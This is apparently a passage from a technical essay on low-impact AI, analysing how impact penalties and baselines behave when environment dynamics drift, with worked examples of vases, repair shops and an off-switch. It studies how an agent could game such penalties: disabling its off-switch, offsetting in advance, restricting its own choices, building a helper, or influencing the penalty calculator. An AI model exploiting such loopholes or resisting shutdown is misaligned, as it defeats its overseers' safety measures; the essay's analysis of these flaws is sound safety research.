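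Krakovna and colleagues' future-task agents learned their baseline by predicting the effects of doing nothing from past experience of doing nothing. In states where they had never tried it, they assumed that the state would stay the same. An agent that had never waited beside a moving belt would therefore treat the belt as stationary. If it had waited there before the rules changed, it could keep using those outdated observations.

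Errors from outdated rules accumulate under the inaction baseline. If the rules can drift by $\varepsilon$ per step in total variation distance, and the agent simulates 100 steps of inaction with the original rules, the errors can add up to $(0 + 1 + \ldots + 99)\,\varepsilon = 4950\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the simulated probability of an event can be off by almost 0.5. The stepwise inaction baseline simulates only one step from the actual previous state, so the same outdated rules give an error of at most $99\varepsilon$, or about 0.01. The hybrid baseline falls between the two because it simulates only the time since the last reward.

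Learning about the drift later doesn't automatically correct the inaction baseline. If the agent finds out at step 50 that the belt started moving at step 30, it has to simulate those 20 steps again under the new rules. If it applies the new rules only from step 50, the sushi in its baseline will still be 20 squares too far back.

The drift also has to be the same when the agent calculates reachability. Take the vase and the repair shop again, with a discount of 0.99 and repairs that always worked until the shop closed for good. This is the relative reachability penalty at each later step:

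| Situation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor broke the vase | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent broke the vase while the shop was open | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The vase was broken from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but with the old rules for the baseline | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

In the last row, the agent is penalized for the shop's closure even though it did nothing, because the vase still counts as repairable in the baseline. This mistake is especially easy to make with a starting-state baseline. Because the starting state never changes, a programmer might calculate its reachabilities once and store them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* describes a similar problem in measuring performance, where a fixed standard of comparison can make an agent look good simply because its environment has changed.

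The second row is a harder case. The agent broke the vase when it was easy to repair, and someone else then closed the shop. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for the combined result. This is useful if the agent can foresee the closure. With a penalty weight of 10 and 15 steps left after the shop closes, it would lose 75 points by leaving the vase broken, so it has a strong reason to get the vase repaired in time. If the closure comes as a surprise, the agent is penalized for a loss it can no longer prevent. The stepwise inaction baseline never penalizes the agent for the closure, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to repair the vase either.

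The counterfactual baseline should include only drift that the agent didn't cause. If the agent used up the last spare parts, the baseline should still contain them.

Naiff and Goel point out that a real agent has to use its own imperfect model of the world to calculate both the baseline and the deviation from it, and that this model changes as the agent learns. They found little research on how this affects impact measures. When the environment drifts, a penalty can change because the world has changed or because the agent has only just noticed an old change.

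### When doing nothing causes an accident

Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that doing nothing can be disastrous when the agent is driving a car. If the agent did nothing on a winding road, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving.

We can calculate the penalty in an example with three states: driving with a full cup, driving with a spilled cup, and crashed. The agent can't undo a spill or a crash, and we ignore discounting. On a straight road, the car is still driving after one step of inaction, and all three states are reachable. Spilling the coffee leaves two of them reachable, so the penalty is 1/3. On a bend, one step of inaction leads to a crash, after which only the crashed state is reachable. That state is also reachable after a spill, so the penalty for spilling is 0.

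Drift can spread this problem to places where inaction used to be safe. If the road ices over and a single step without steering now ends in a crash even on the straight, the penalty for spilling the coffee falls from 1/3 to 0 everywhere. The penalty then no longer discourages spills, even though the agent knows the new rules perfectly and its counterfactual includes the same ice. An attainable utility penalty would also penalize the agent for steering, just as it penalized the repair of the workshop's tools. In a footnote, Wainwright and Eckersley imagine an agent that takes its hands off the wheel because that seems least disruptive.

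Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that designers have to find such a baseline before they can use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. The inaction baseline isn't always safe, because an agent that takes over a moving car could crash if it does nothing.

For Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. If someone would have died even without the agent, that death is not part of the agent's impact. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but it doesn't answer the coffee example, because the same comparison also excuses harm the agent does cause, as long as inaction would have been worse.

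### Other candidates for the baseline

An alternative to the no-op baseline is to imagine that the AI was never switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that the signal that turns on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the world in which the signal arrived with the world in which it didn't. Both come from the same probability distribution, so both include any drift that the AI expects and doesn't cause. This baseline also covers the effects of the AI's presence, which a no-op leaves out. To keep those effects small, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest hiding the AI in a sealed box so that nobody can see whether it is on.

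One objection to using a world where the AI fails to start as the baseline is that people would try again, so that world would soon contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and suggest that the AI could be made to ignore such attempts, but they leave the details aside. They are more concerned about chaos. In their example, the AI serves apricots for breakfast to an unpredictable voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of them, and Alice wins by that one vote. They don't want this to count as high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election. They therefore count only differences that the AI could have predicted, across a huge number of broad measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

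Wainwright and Eckersley use something similar to score side effects in SafeLife. They let the board run for another 1,000 steps after the episode, once with the agent's changes and once without, and compare the average density of each type of cell. This gives stable results as long as the board keeps returning to the same range of states. They consider that a safe assumption under SafeLife's fixed rules, but it would not be safe under drift. Suppose the agent destroys a pattern just before the episode ends, and a rule change would have wiped it out 100 steps later anyway. The pattern then appears in only a tenth of the inaction states, so its destruction counts for a tenth as much.

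A designer could also replace inaction with a sensible routine, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues mention this option but note that such a routine is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that writing a safe policy takes expert time and isn't always possible. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a deliberately less capable policy to represent what normally happens, and penalizing the main agent for departing from it. Either kind of routine can become outdated. A policy that learned to follow dry roads may skid on ice, and the main agent would then get no penalty for damage that the skid would have caused anyway.

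Another proposal is to use what people expected the agent to do as the baseline. People expect drivers to steer, so ordinary driving would have almost no impact and a crash would have a large one. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, every driver has an enormous impact on everyone else by continuing to steer, because the car could otherwise crash. But the agent would need a lot of information from people to learn what they expected, and their expectations may be vague or contradictory. People also take time to update their expectations when the environment drifts. If they haven't heard that the repair shop has closed, they may still expect the agent to handle the vases as casually as before, and the baseline would then allow it to.

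*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related idea from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, for agents that can hand over any decision to a human. An agent's performance is compared with how well it would do if it always handed over. Kosoy proposed this for judging performance, but it could also serve as a baseline for impact. The baseline would adapt to any drift that the human notices, without anyone having to rewrite it. For example, a human driver slows down on ice. But the agent would have to predict what the human would do under the new dynamics, and it may never have seen a human drive on ice.

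## Effects that arrive later, and the forecasts needed to charge for them

The stepwise inaction baseline skips only the agent's last action, so it can miss harm that takes more than one step to happen. The usual fix is to simulate further into the future from both the state after the action and the state after inaction. When the dynamics drift, the simulation must also predict the drift, and a wrong prediction can make the penalty ten or even ninety times too small.

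### What a one-step comparison misses

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so the agent's state looks much like the baseline. By the time the vase falls off the end and breaks, the baseline has restarted from a state in which the vase was already on the belt. The vase now breaks in the baseline too, so the agent never gets a penalty for it. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with a vase that the agent drops from a high-rise building.

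Reachability and attainable utility measures treat these two examples differently. Nobody can catch the falling vase, so every state with a whole vase becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, and an agent with an accurate model of the dynamics gets the penalty right away. The agent could still take the other vase off the belt. Because reachability assumes the best policy, a whole vase counts as almost fully reachable until the last moment, and after that the baseline includes the loss. The one-step comparison therefore mostly misses harm that the agent could still prevent but won't.

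The same thing happens with gains. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Its only auxiliary reward function gives 1 point for every step in which it is on. Disabling the switch at step 1 is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, which they value at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty for disabling the switch at step 1 is then

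$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$$

A comparison with actual shutdown, which is worth 0, would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount of 0.996. The true one-step penalty seems to be even lower. It should be 0, because the agent is also on during the first step if it does nothing, which makes the two values equal. In their experiments, the agent that used the one-step comparison left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those weights it never completed an ordinary task.

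### Inaction rollouts

An inaction rollout is the sequence of states that follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. To catch delayed effects, we compare a rollout from the agent's current state with one from the baseline state. In the belt example, the vase breaks in the first rollout and stays whole in the second.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single moment, step 9 of a 20-step episode. Their planning agents simulate the action followed by no-ops until that step, then compare the auxiliary values. This version passed the off-switch test and the other four tests. The length of the rollout made little difference as long as it included the relevant event.

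Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole future instead. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ according to $x$, such as the reachability of state $x$ from $s$, then the rollout value is

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\right)$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s_t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation measure then uses rollout values in place of ordinary ones. In a deterministic environment, with $I(s)$ for the state that follows $s$ after one no-op, the sum becomes

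$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s))$$

Implementations should start from the sum, because the recursion printed in the paper multiplies both terms by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the recursion would make the penalty for a permanent loss about a hundred times too small and give each later step about a hundredth of the weight of the step before.

If nothing in the environment moves by itself and the rules are fixed, $I(s) = s$ and the rollouts make no difference. Otherwise the agent needs a model of what happens when it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model. Their recursive implementation also assumed a deterministic environment, so they have no stepwise results for the off-switch environment, which is not deterministic.

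More recent methods often keep the one-step comparison. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses the difference $Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)$, and the seasonal grid experiment in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* compares each move with staying put for one step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* defines inaction as an imaginary action that leaves the world as it is. In this baseline, a vase rolling toward the edge of a table would stay on the table, so its fall would count as impact whatever the agent did. An agent that could stop the vase would lower its penalty by doing so, which brings back the incentive to interfere.

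### The shop that is about to close

In the repair-shop example, the penalty for breaking a vase just before the shop closed was only 0.005, even with a perfect forecast. Rollouts can correct this error because they also cover later moments, when the agent can no longer have the vase repaired.

Suppose the agent has just broken the vase, the shop closes in $k$ steps, and $\gamma = \gamma_r = 0.99$. In the baseline rollout the vase stays whole, so the reachability of the whole vase is always 1. In the rollout from the agent's state the vase stays broken. The reachability of the whole vase is then 0.99 while the shop is open and 0 afterward. The first $k$ steps have a total weight of $1 - 0.99^k$. There are two states, and the agent loses nothing on the broken one, so the relative reachability penalty is

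$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - 0.99\,(1 - 0.99^k)\right] = 0.005 + 0.495 \cdot 0.99^k$$

Here is the penalty for breaking the vase with and without rollouts. The last row assumes there is no shop. As before, these are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

| What is going to happen | Forecast, no rollouts | Snapshot rollouts | Forecast rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop closes in 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.453 |
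| Shop closes in 100 steps | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.186 |
| Shop is closed, opens in 10 steps | 0.052 | 0.5 | 0.008 |
| Something else destroys the vase in 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.048 |

Rollouts under snapshot dynamics don't help in the first two rows, because the simulated shop stays open forever. With a forecast, the penalty is about 90 times as large if the shop closes in 10 steps. At a penalty weight of 10, an agent would break the vase to save 2 points only if the shop was going to stay open for at least 93 more steps.

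The agent needs the forecast both to simulate which states follow from doing nothing and to calculate what is reachable from each of those states under the rules that apply at that later moment. In the shop example, the simulated states never change because a broken vase stays broken, so the whole increase from 0.005 to 0.453 comes from the reachabilities. A programmer who forecast the states but calculated reachability only once, using today's rules, would still get 0.005.

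The choice between one later moment and an average also matters more under drift. If the shop closes in 10 steps, a single comparison 9 steps ahead gives a penalty of 0.005, and one 10 steps ahead gives 0.5. Turner and colleagues could choose a suitable length because they knew that the off-switch mattered within two steps. An agent in a drifting environment usually doesn't know when the relevant event will happen. An average depends less on picking the right moment, although the discount still limits how far ahead it reaches. If the rollouts used $\gamma = 0.9$, a closure 10 steps away would give a penalty of 0.178, and a closure 100 steps away would have practically no effect.

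### A vase that will break anyway

In the last row of the table, suppose builders will demolish the room in 10 steps, with the vase in it. The whole vase is reachable in the baseline rollout for only the first 10 steps, so the penalty for breaking it now is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.99^{10}\right) = 0.048$$

This penalty seems about right if the forecast is right, since the agent has deprived people of the vase for only 10 steps. But if the builders cancel the demolition, the correct penalty is 0.5, because the vase would have lasted. At a penalty weight of 10, the agent expected to lose about 0.5 points instead of 5, so it broke the vase for a shortcut worth 2 points.

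The agent doesn't need to be very sure of the demolition. If it believes with probability $p$ that the vase will be destroyed anyway, the average penalty is $0.5 - 0.452p$. This falls below 0.2, the level at which the shortcut becomes worthwhile, once $p$ is above about 0.66. An agent could therefore break the vase while believing that it otherwise had a one-in-three chance of surviving.

A pessimistic forecast therefore isn't always a cautious one. Forecasting that the repair shop will close raises the penalty for breaking things, while forecasting that the vase will be ruined anyway lowers the penalty for breaking it. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's worst-case planner works with task reward, for which "worst" has a clear meaning. To be cautious about an impact penalty, an agent would have to assume that repairs will get harder but that everything it might damage would otherwise have lasted.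 These assumptions can contradict each other, for example if the same flood would close the shop and ruin the vase.

This problem is worse when an object is lost only because the rollout leaves out the agent. Suppose a potted plant dies after 10 steps without water, and the agent's job includes watering it. Nobody waters the plant in any inaction rollout, so the penalty for destroying it is at most 0.048, however long it would have lived in the agent's care. In the earlier driving example, spilling the coffee on a straight road gave a penalty of 1/3. If there is a bend 10 steps ahead, the car crashes there in the rollout, and the penalty falls to $\frac{1}{3}(1 - 0.99^{10}) = 0.03$. With rollouts, the driving problem therefore affects the straight road before a bend as well as the bend itself.

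### Forecasts without a date

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows when the shop will close. For unannounced drift, the best it can have is a probability. Suppose the shop closes for good with probability $h$ at each step. It is then still open after $k$ steps with probability $(1-h)^k$, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.99\,(1-h)}\right]$$

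This is 0.005 if $h = 0$, 0.050 if $h = 0.001$, and 0.251 if $h = 0.01$. So rollouts can help even when the agent doesn't know when a shop will close, as long as it has a rough idea of how often shops close. If the true chance is 1% per step, an agent that ignores closures, as one using a snapshot does, gets a penalty fifty times too small.

Estimating $h$ even roughly is hard, though. If $h$ is 0.01, a shop still has a 37% chance of staying open for 100 steps, so staying open that long is weak evidence that it is unlikely to close. A shop can also close for good only once, so the agent has to learn the rate from other shops or be told it.

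*Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) uses a bound similar to the simulation lemma to justify reusing old Q-values when the environment has changed only a little, though it acknowledges that the bound is loose. Such reuse is poorly suited to rollout penalties because a small change in the dynamics can change the penalty a lot. Raising $h$ from 0.001 to 0.01 changes one probability by less than one percentage point but makes the penalty five times as large.

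### The open door

Even with a perfect forecast, the stepwise baseline has a problem that rollouts don't fix. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to the store. The wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

With rollouts, the agent gets a penalty when it opens the door, because the vase will break if the agent then does nothing. One step later, the baseline starts with the door already open and the vase breaks there too, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it would take time and wouldn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent goes to the store and the vase breaks. If the deviation measure also counts gains, as attainable utility does, closing the door brings a second penalty for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken.

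Before opening the door, the agent would give up some reward to have a spring fitted to pull it shut, because the vase would then survive in the rollout and the penalty would disappear. Once the door is open, the agent wouldn't spend even one step closing it by hand, even though that would also save the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline for this reason. With this baseline, the measure keeps comparing the house with one whose door never opened, so the agent can avoid later penalties by closing the door. But the agent may also undo what its task was meant to achieve, like the one that put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

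The repair shop shows how the two baselines differ in numbers. Suppose the agent breaks the vase $k$ steps before the shop closes. With the inaction baseline and no rollouts, the penalty is 0.005 at each step while the shop is open and 0.5 at each step after that, for as long as the vase stays broken. If we discount these penalties, add them up, and multiply by $1-\gamma$, we get

$$0.005\,(1 - 0.99^k) + 0.5 \cdot 0.99^k = 0.005 + 0.495 \cdot 0.99^k$$

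This is the same as the earlier rollout penalty. A stepwise agent with rollouts therefore gets all the penalties in advance, scaled down by a factor of 100, on the assumption that it will never have the vase repaired. An agent with the inaction baseline gets them one at a time and can stop them by going to the shop before it closes. Because of the factor of 100, a designer who switches between the baselines also has to change $\lambda$.

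For the stepwise agent, if only losses count, a repair adds a further 0.005 to the penalty, since the broken state becomes slightly harder to reach. If gains count too, a penalty without rollouts discourages repairs mainly in the shop's last step. Rollouts make this considerably worse. A repair made 10 steps before closing gets a penalty of about 0.46, because the rollout compares it with a future in which nobody ever repairs the vase.

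The inaction baseline misses effects that arrive after the episode ends. If the agent breaks the vase, reaches its goal, and stops 12 steps before the shop closes, it receives none of the 0.5 penalties. A rollout from the final state would add a penalty of 0.444 at the end, giving the agent a reason to go to the shop first.

### What the agent does in the rollout

Lindner and colleagues accept inaction for the rollout from the baseline state, but object to it for the rollout from the agent's state. In their example, an agent jumps and the rollout then has it do nothing. It cannot prepare for its landing, so the penalty reflects a fall that would never happen. Many useful actions, such as lifting a vase to set it down somewhere else, are safe only because of what the agent does next. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout from the agent's state should follow something other than inaction,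 such as the agent's current policy.

This would solve the jumping problem, but using the current policy would solve the problem of the open door only if the agent can commit itself to following through. If the agent's policy is to break the vase and have it repaired within five steps, the penalty for breaking it is only about 0.0002. If the policy doesn't include the repair, the penalty is 0.453 when the shop closes in 10 steps. But once the vase is broken, the agent has already received the penalty, and the trip to the shop only takes time. An agent that predicts its own behavior correctly would therefore expect to skip the repair, and the penalty would be 0.453.

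It also penalizes the agent repeatedly for the same plan. Suppose an agent needs 10 steps to fetch a pan and heat it before it breaks the eggs for an omelette. At each of those steps, the eggs end up broken in the rollout that follows its policy and stay whole in the rollout that follows inaction. If the broken eggs count like an irreparable vase, the penalties add up to about 5.2 instead of 0.5. At a penalty weight of 10, that is 52 points, more than the 50 that an omelette was worth in the earlier example. Waiting doesn't help, because a no-op followed by the same policy still leads to broken eggs. The stepwise baseline no longer counts each effect only once or leaves inaction unpenalized, the two properties that made it attractive.

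Using the agent's policy in both rollouts removes the repetition but also most of the protection. If the policy is to break the vase, skipping one action only delays the breakage by a step, so the penalty for breaking an irreparable vase falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The more strongly the policy favors doing damage, the smaller the penalty for that damage.

There is also a good argument for keeping some form of inaction rollout, because people may switch the agent off halfway through a plan, and the rollout shows what would happen then. A robot that goes limp when it loses power risks breaking a vase it is carrying over a stone floor. Rollouts under its current policy would not capture that risk, because in them the robot always finishes carrying the vase.

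A fixed stopping routine may be better than either. In the rollout, the robot would land and put down whatever it was holding before doing nothing, and the car would pull over before stopping. The penalty would no longer depend on the agent's own plans, and the coffee in the car would no longer count as lost at the next bend. The routine would cover switching off only if the real off-switch triggered it, so it would not cover a power failure. It would also need updating as the environment drifts, since pulling over is safe only while the road has a dry shoulder.

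## When the agent itself changes what is reversible

An agent can change what is reversible, for example by closing or building a repair shop. Relative reachability and attainable utility both handle this badly because they compare two states under a single set of rules. If an action changes the rules but not the described state, there is no difference to measure and the penalty is zero.

### Closing the shop

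Suppose the state records both the vase and the shop, which gives four states. The vase is intact and the shop is open. Breaking the vase, having it repaired, and closing the shop each take one step, and nobody can reopen the shop. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, closing it has these effects:

| State | Reachability after doing nothing | Reachability after closing the shop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
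| Broken, open | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Intact, closed | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken, closed | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0 |

The relative reachability penalty is $(1 + 0.99)/4 = 0.4975$. If the state records only the vase, the penalty is 0, because the vase is intact with or without the closure.

The 0.4975 penalty, though, comes only from losing the two states in which the shop is open. It would be the same if the shop sold bread, because an agent with an intact vase doesn't need a repair to reach any of the four states. Repairs matter once the vase is broken. Closing the repair shop then gives a penalty of 0.743, compared with 0.25 for closing a bakery when the vase can't be repaired.

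Leaving out the shop's status also makes the penalty depend on the order of events. These are the penalties under the stepwise inaction baseline, without rollouts, for an agent that always knows the current rules:

| What the agent does | Status in the state | Status left out |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase, then closes the shop | 0.005 + 0.743 = 0.748 | 0.005 + 0 = 0.005 |
| Closes the shop, then breaks the vase | 0.498 + 0.25 = 0.748 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

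Both orders end with a broken vase and a closed shop. With the status left out, the first order is a hundred times cheaper.

A designer who can't include the shop in the state could calculate reachability from the actual state under the rules as the agent has left them, and reachability from the baseline under the rules as they would otherwise have been. Both orders then give a total of 0.5. But closing the shop while the vase is intact still incurs no penalty, and the agent gets none if a visitor breaks the vase the next day, even though closing the shop made the damage permanent.

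Attainable utility has the same limitation. Suppose many auxiliary functions each give the four states random rewards between 0 and 1, and ignore the few steps it takes to move between states. An agent that can reach all four states can settle in the best one, which is worth 0.8 per step on average. After closing the shop, it can reach only two states, and the better one is worth 0.67 on average, so the scaled penalty is about 1/6. If the state description leaves out the shop, the penalty is again 0.

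### Rules that respond to the policy

Sometimes an agent's policy changes the environment's dynamics even though no single action does. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments whose rewards and transition function depend on the agent's policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives recommender systems and autonomous driving as examples, and treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which the policy does not affect the dynamics.

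A central idea in this work is the performatively stable policy, the best policy for the environment it produces. Mandal and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the dynamics, an agent that repeatedly optimizes a slightly modified objective will settle on such a policy. None of these papers deals with impact penalties, but the repair shop example shows what could happen with them.

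Suppose the shop survives only if people keep bringing it broken vases. The penalty weight is 10, and breaking a vase saves the agent 2 points. A careless agent keeps the shop in business, so the penalty for each breakage is only 0.05 points and the agent has no reason to change. If the agent is careful and breaks nothing, the shop goes bankrupt. The penalty for a breakage is then 5 points, so the agent stays careful. Both policies are stable, and which one the agent learns may depend on whether the shop was open when training began.

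A bankruptcy is also a sudden change. Mandal and colleagues assume, among other things, that a small change in policy has only a small effect on the environment. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generally does not rely on that assumption, so it better suits cases where reversibility can vanish at a threshold.

### Building a means of repair first

Now suppose there is no shop, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points, and the agent can give up 1 point to build a shop. If the state leaves out the shop, building it adds no impact penalty, and the penalty for breaking the vase afterwards is only 0.05 points. The agent gains 0.95 points overall by building the shop and breaking the vase. Under the stepwise baseline, it has no reason to have the vase repaired. It could even tear down the shop afterwards without a further penalty, leaving the vase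 permanently broken for a total penalty of 0.05 points.

The inaction baseline closes this loophole. The vase is intact in that baseline, so if it is still broken when the shop is gone, the agent loses 5 points at every step. This gives the agent a good reason to get the vase repaired first.

Including the shop in the state also removes most of the advantage of building it first. If the agent can build or dismantle a shop in one step, it can break the vase and build the shop later. Reachability is calculated under the best policy, so it already includes that route. Breaking the vase without a shop gives a penalty of 0.0099, while building the shop first gives a total of 0.00995. Building first helps only if construction is slow or the chance to build might disappear. If nobody can ever dismantle the shop, building it gives a penalty of 0.4975, the same as closing one permanently, because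 the states without a shop become unreachable.

Preparing for repairs is often sensible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which analyzes software agents whose instructions change midway through a task, proves that once an agent has taken an action it can compensate for but not undo, no algorithm can avoid the overhead of compensating. The only way to reduce that overhead is to change the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default or by putting off irreversible steps. The agent in that setting has to carry out the repair when the new instruction arrives, whereas an impact penalty requires only that a repair be possible. An agent could therefore avoid the penalty by preparing for repairs it never makes.

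*Towards a New Impact Measure* calls this "ex ante offsetting", meaning early actions that set up events to reduce later penalties. The essay proposes a test, intent verification, that penalizes any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Building a shop doesn't help an agent cross a room, so the test would penalize it. It would also penalize an agent for buying glue before carrying vases it had no intention of breaking. The essay acknowledges that the test may be too strict, but treats that as better than being too lax. The causal test that Lindner and colleagues propose for offsetting is too lax here, because it protects only the consequences of reaching the goal. The shop isn't one of them, so the agent could build it freely.

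A better test would probably be whether the agent will use the shop, and whether the shop will last until then. Neither deviation measure captures this directly.

The two measures do differ in how they treat building the shop. Relative reachability ignores gains, so if the state leaves out the shop, building it is never penalized. Attainable utility also penalizes gains, but the shop only produces a gain if something is already broken. Suppose some tools are broken, the shop takes 100 steps to build, and every auxiliary function rewards only working tools. Each step of construction brings that reward one step closer, which gives a scaled penalty of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty for the whole job is 0.68 points, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds. If nothing is broken yet, the shop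 doesn't change the attainable value of these functions, so building it adds no penalty. Attainable utility therefore discourages an agent from building a shop to repair existing damage, but not from building one in advance to reduce the penalty for damage it is about to cause.

### Restricting its own later choices

An agent can also lower its penalties by reducing what it is able to do. Stuart Armstrong, co-author of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argues that this makes impact penalties time-inconsistent. Armstrong's agent has a reason to accept a loss in order to restrict its own future choices. A time-consistent agent in a fixed environment would have such a reason only in special cases, such as games against other agents.

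His example is a robot in a gridworld that earns a reward $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary function gives $p$ the first time it stands on a red button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, and moving from $n$ to $m$ steps away from that button is penalized by $p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$. The straight route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red button. A detour takes 46 steps and leads up to 30 steps away from the red button.

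The robot can also, as a free action, stop itself from moving south for a while. The red button lies three squares south of the middle of the straight route, so during the block the robot couldn't get there however close it came. It gets one penalty for imposing the block and then walks straight to the blue button without any more. These are the total penalties, in units of $p$:

| What the robot does | Total penalty | At $\gamma = 0.9$ | At $\gamma = 0.99$ |
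|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight | $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$ | 0.50 | 0.076 |
| Takes the detour | $2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$ | 0.87 | 0.385 |
| Blocks south for 31 turns, walks straight | $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{34}$ | 0.45 | 0.222 |
| Blocks south for 12 turns, walks straight | $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15}$ | 0.27 | 0.072 |

Armstrong uses a block of more than 30 turns and concludes that it beats both unrestricted routes, but this is true only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.91. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot does better by walking straight. The argument still works with a shorter block. Twelve turns are just enough to cover the walk, and the penalty is then that of walking straight multiplied by $\gamma^4(1+\gamma^4)/2$, a factor that is less than 1 for any $\gamma$ below 1.

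The starting-state and inaction baselines create a similar incentive. In both, the imaginary robot stays seven steps from the red button, so the real robot gains by making sure it can never reach the button in fewer than seven steps.

This differs from the usual kind of time inconsistency. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent that buys a gym membership to exercise, and then prefers to go home. Such an agent might want to stop its future self from going home. Armstrong's robot never wanted to go south, so it gives up only choices it wouldn't have made. But a new kind of objective can introduce inconsistency even when it isn't meant to imitate human weakness. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) warns that any modification of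 a consistent objective, including simple reward engineering, may make it inconsistent.

Armstrong attributes the problem to calculating what the agent could achieve with its best policy, which depends on the actions it has available, rather than to restarting the baseline at every step. A penalty that counted broken vases would depend only on the state, so it would give the agent no reason to restrict itself. The argument applies to both relative reachability and attainable utility because they optimize over the agent's policies.

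### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that the penalized reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues point out that this reward defines a new Markov decision process, in which the best policy today is still the best policy tomorrow. Armstrong's example avoids this result only because the block is outside the formal environment. If the state included whether the robot can go south, the agent would be consistent.

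This is correct, but the robot would still block itself, now as part of a consistent plan. Armstrong makes the same point himself, since removing an action is almost the same as adding a state in which that action does nothing. The objection is that the penalty depends on whether the agent has restricted its own actions, and calling the agent consistent doesn't answer that.

The assumption that this action takes no time or effort is also questionable. A real robot would need both to disable its ability to turn south, and it wouldn't bother if they outweighed the gain, which is only $0.004p$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. It also isn't always bad for an agent to restrict itself. An agent that trades general abilities for one narrow ability its task needs may be doing just what the designer hoped for.

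A more practical reply is to have something other than the agent calculate the penalty, always using the agent's original set of actions. The block would then no longer reduce the robot's penalty. Relying on this seems unwise to me, since the agent may still be able to influence whatever does the calculating.

 It also works only if the robot can't pass off a restriction as a fault.

Turner later proposed using the task reward as the auxiliary function, so that the agent can't lower its measured ability without lowering its ability to do its task. Armstrong replied that the agent could build a helper. If the agent finishes the helper on schedule, the helper holds the agent still for one turn and then pursues the task. If the agent finishes a turn late, the helper starts on the task at once. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected reward at every turn, so building the helper adds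 no penalty. Turner lists this among the unsolved problems.

### Whether drift makes it worse

Drift does not add to the problem if the agent's model includes it. Including time in the state makes the dynamics fixed again, so the penalized agent still has one plan and follows it.

A problem arises when the agent's model omits drift. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that its agent expects to judge a plan tomorrow the same way it does today. The proof assumes that the unit of impact stays constant and that the agent never expects its model to change in a particular direction. An agent that relies on a fixed snapshot of the dynamics violates the second assumption if it knows which way they are drifting.

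Suppose an agent plans its route with a forecast but, to save computation, calculates its penalty from a snapshot. It has to cross the room tomorrow, and the repair shop closes for good tonight. The penalty for breaking the vase will be 5 points tomorrow, so the agent would walk around it then. Today the penalty is only 0.05. If a special trip reduces its reward by 1 point, the agent gains 0.95 by going to the room today just to break the vase, which clears the straight path for tomorrow. With forecast rollouts, a closure 10 steps away would raise today's penalty to about 4.5 points, and the agent would leave the vase alone.

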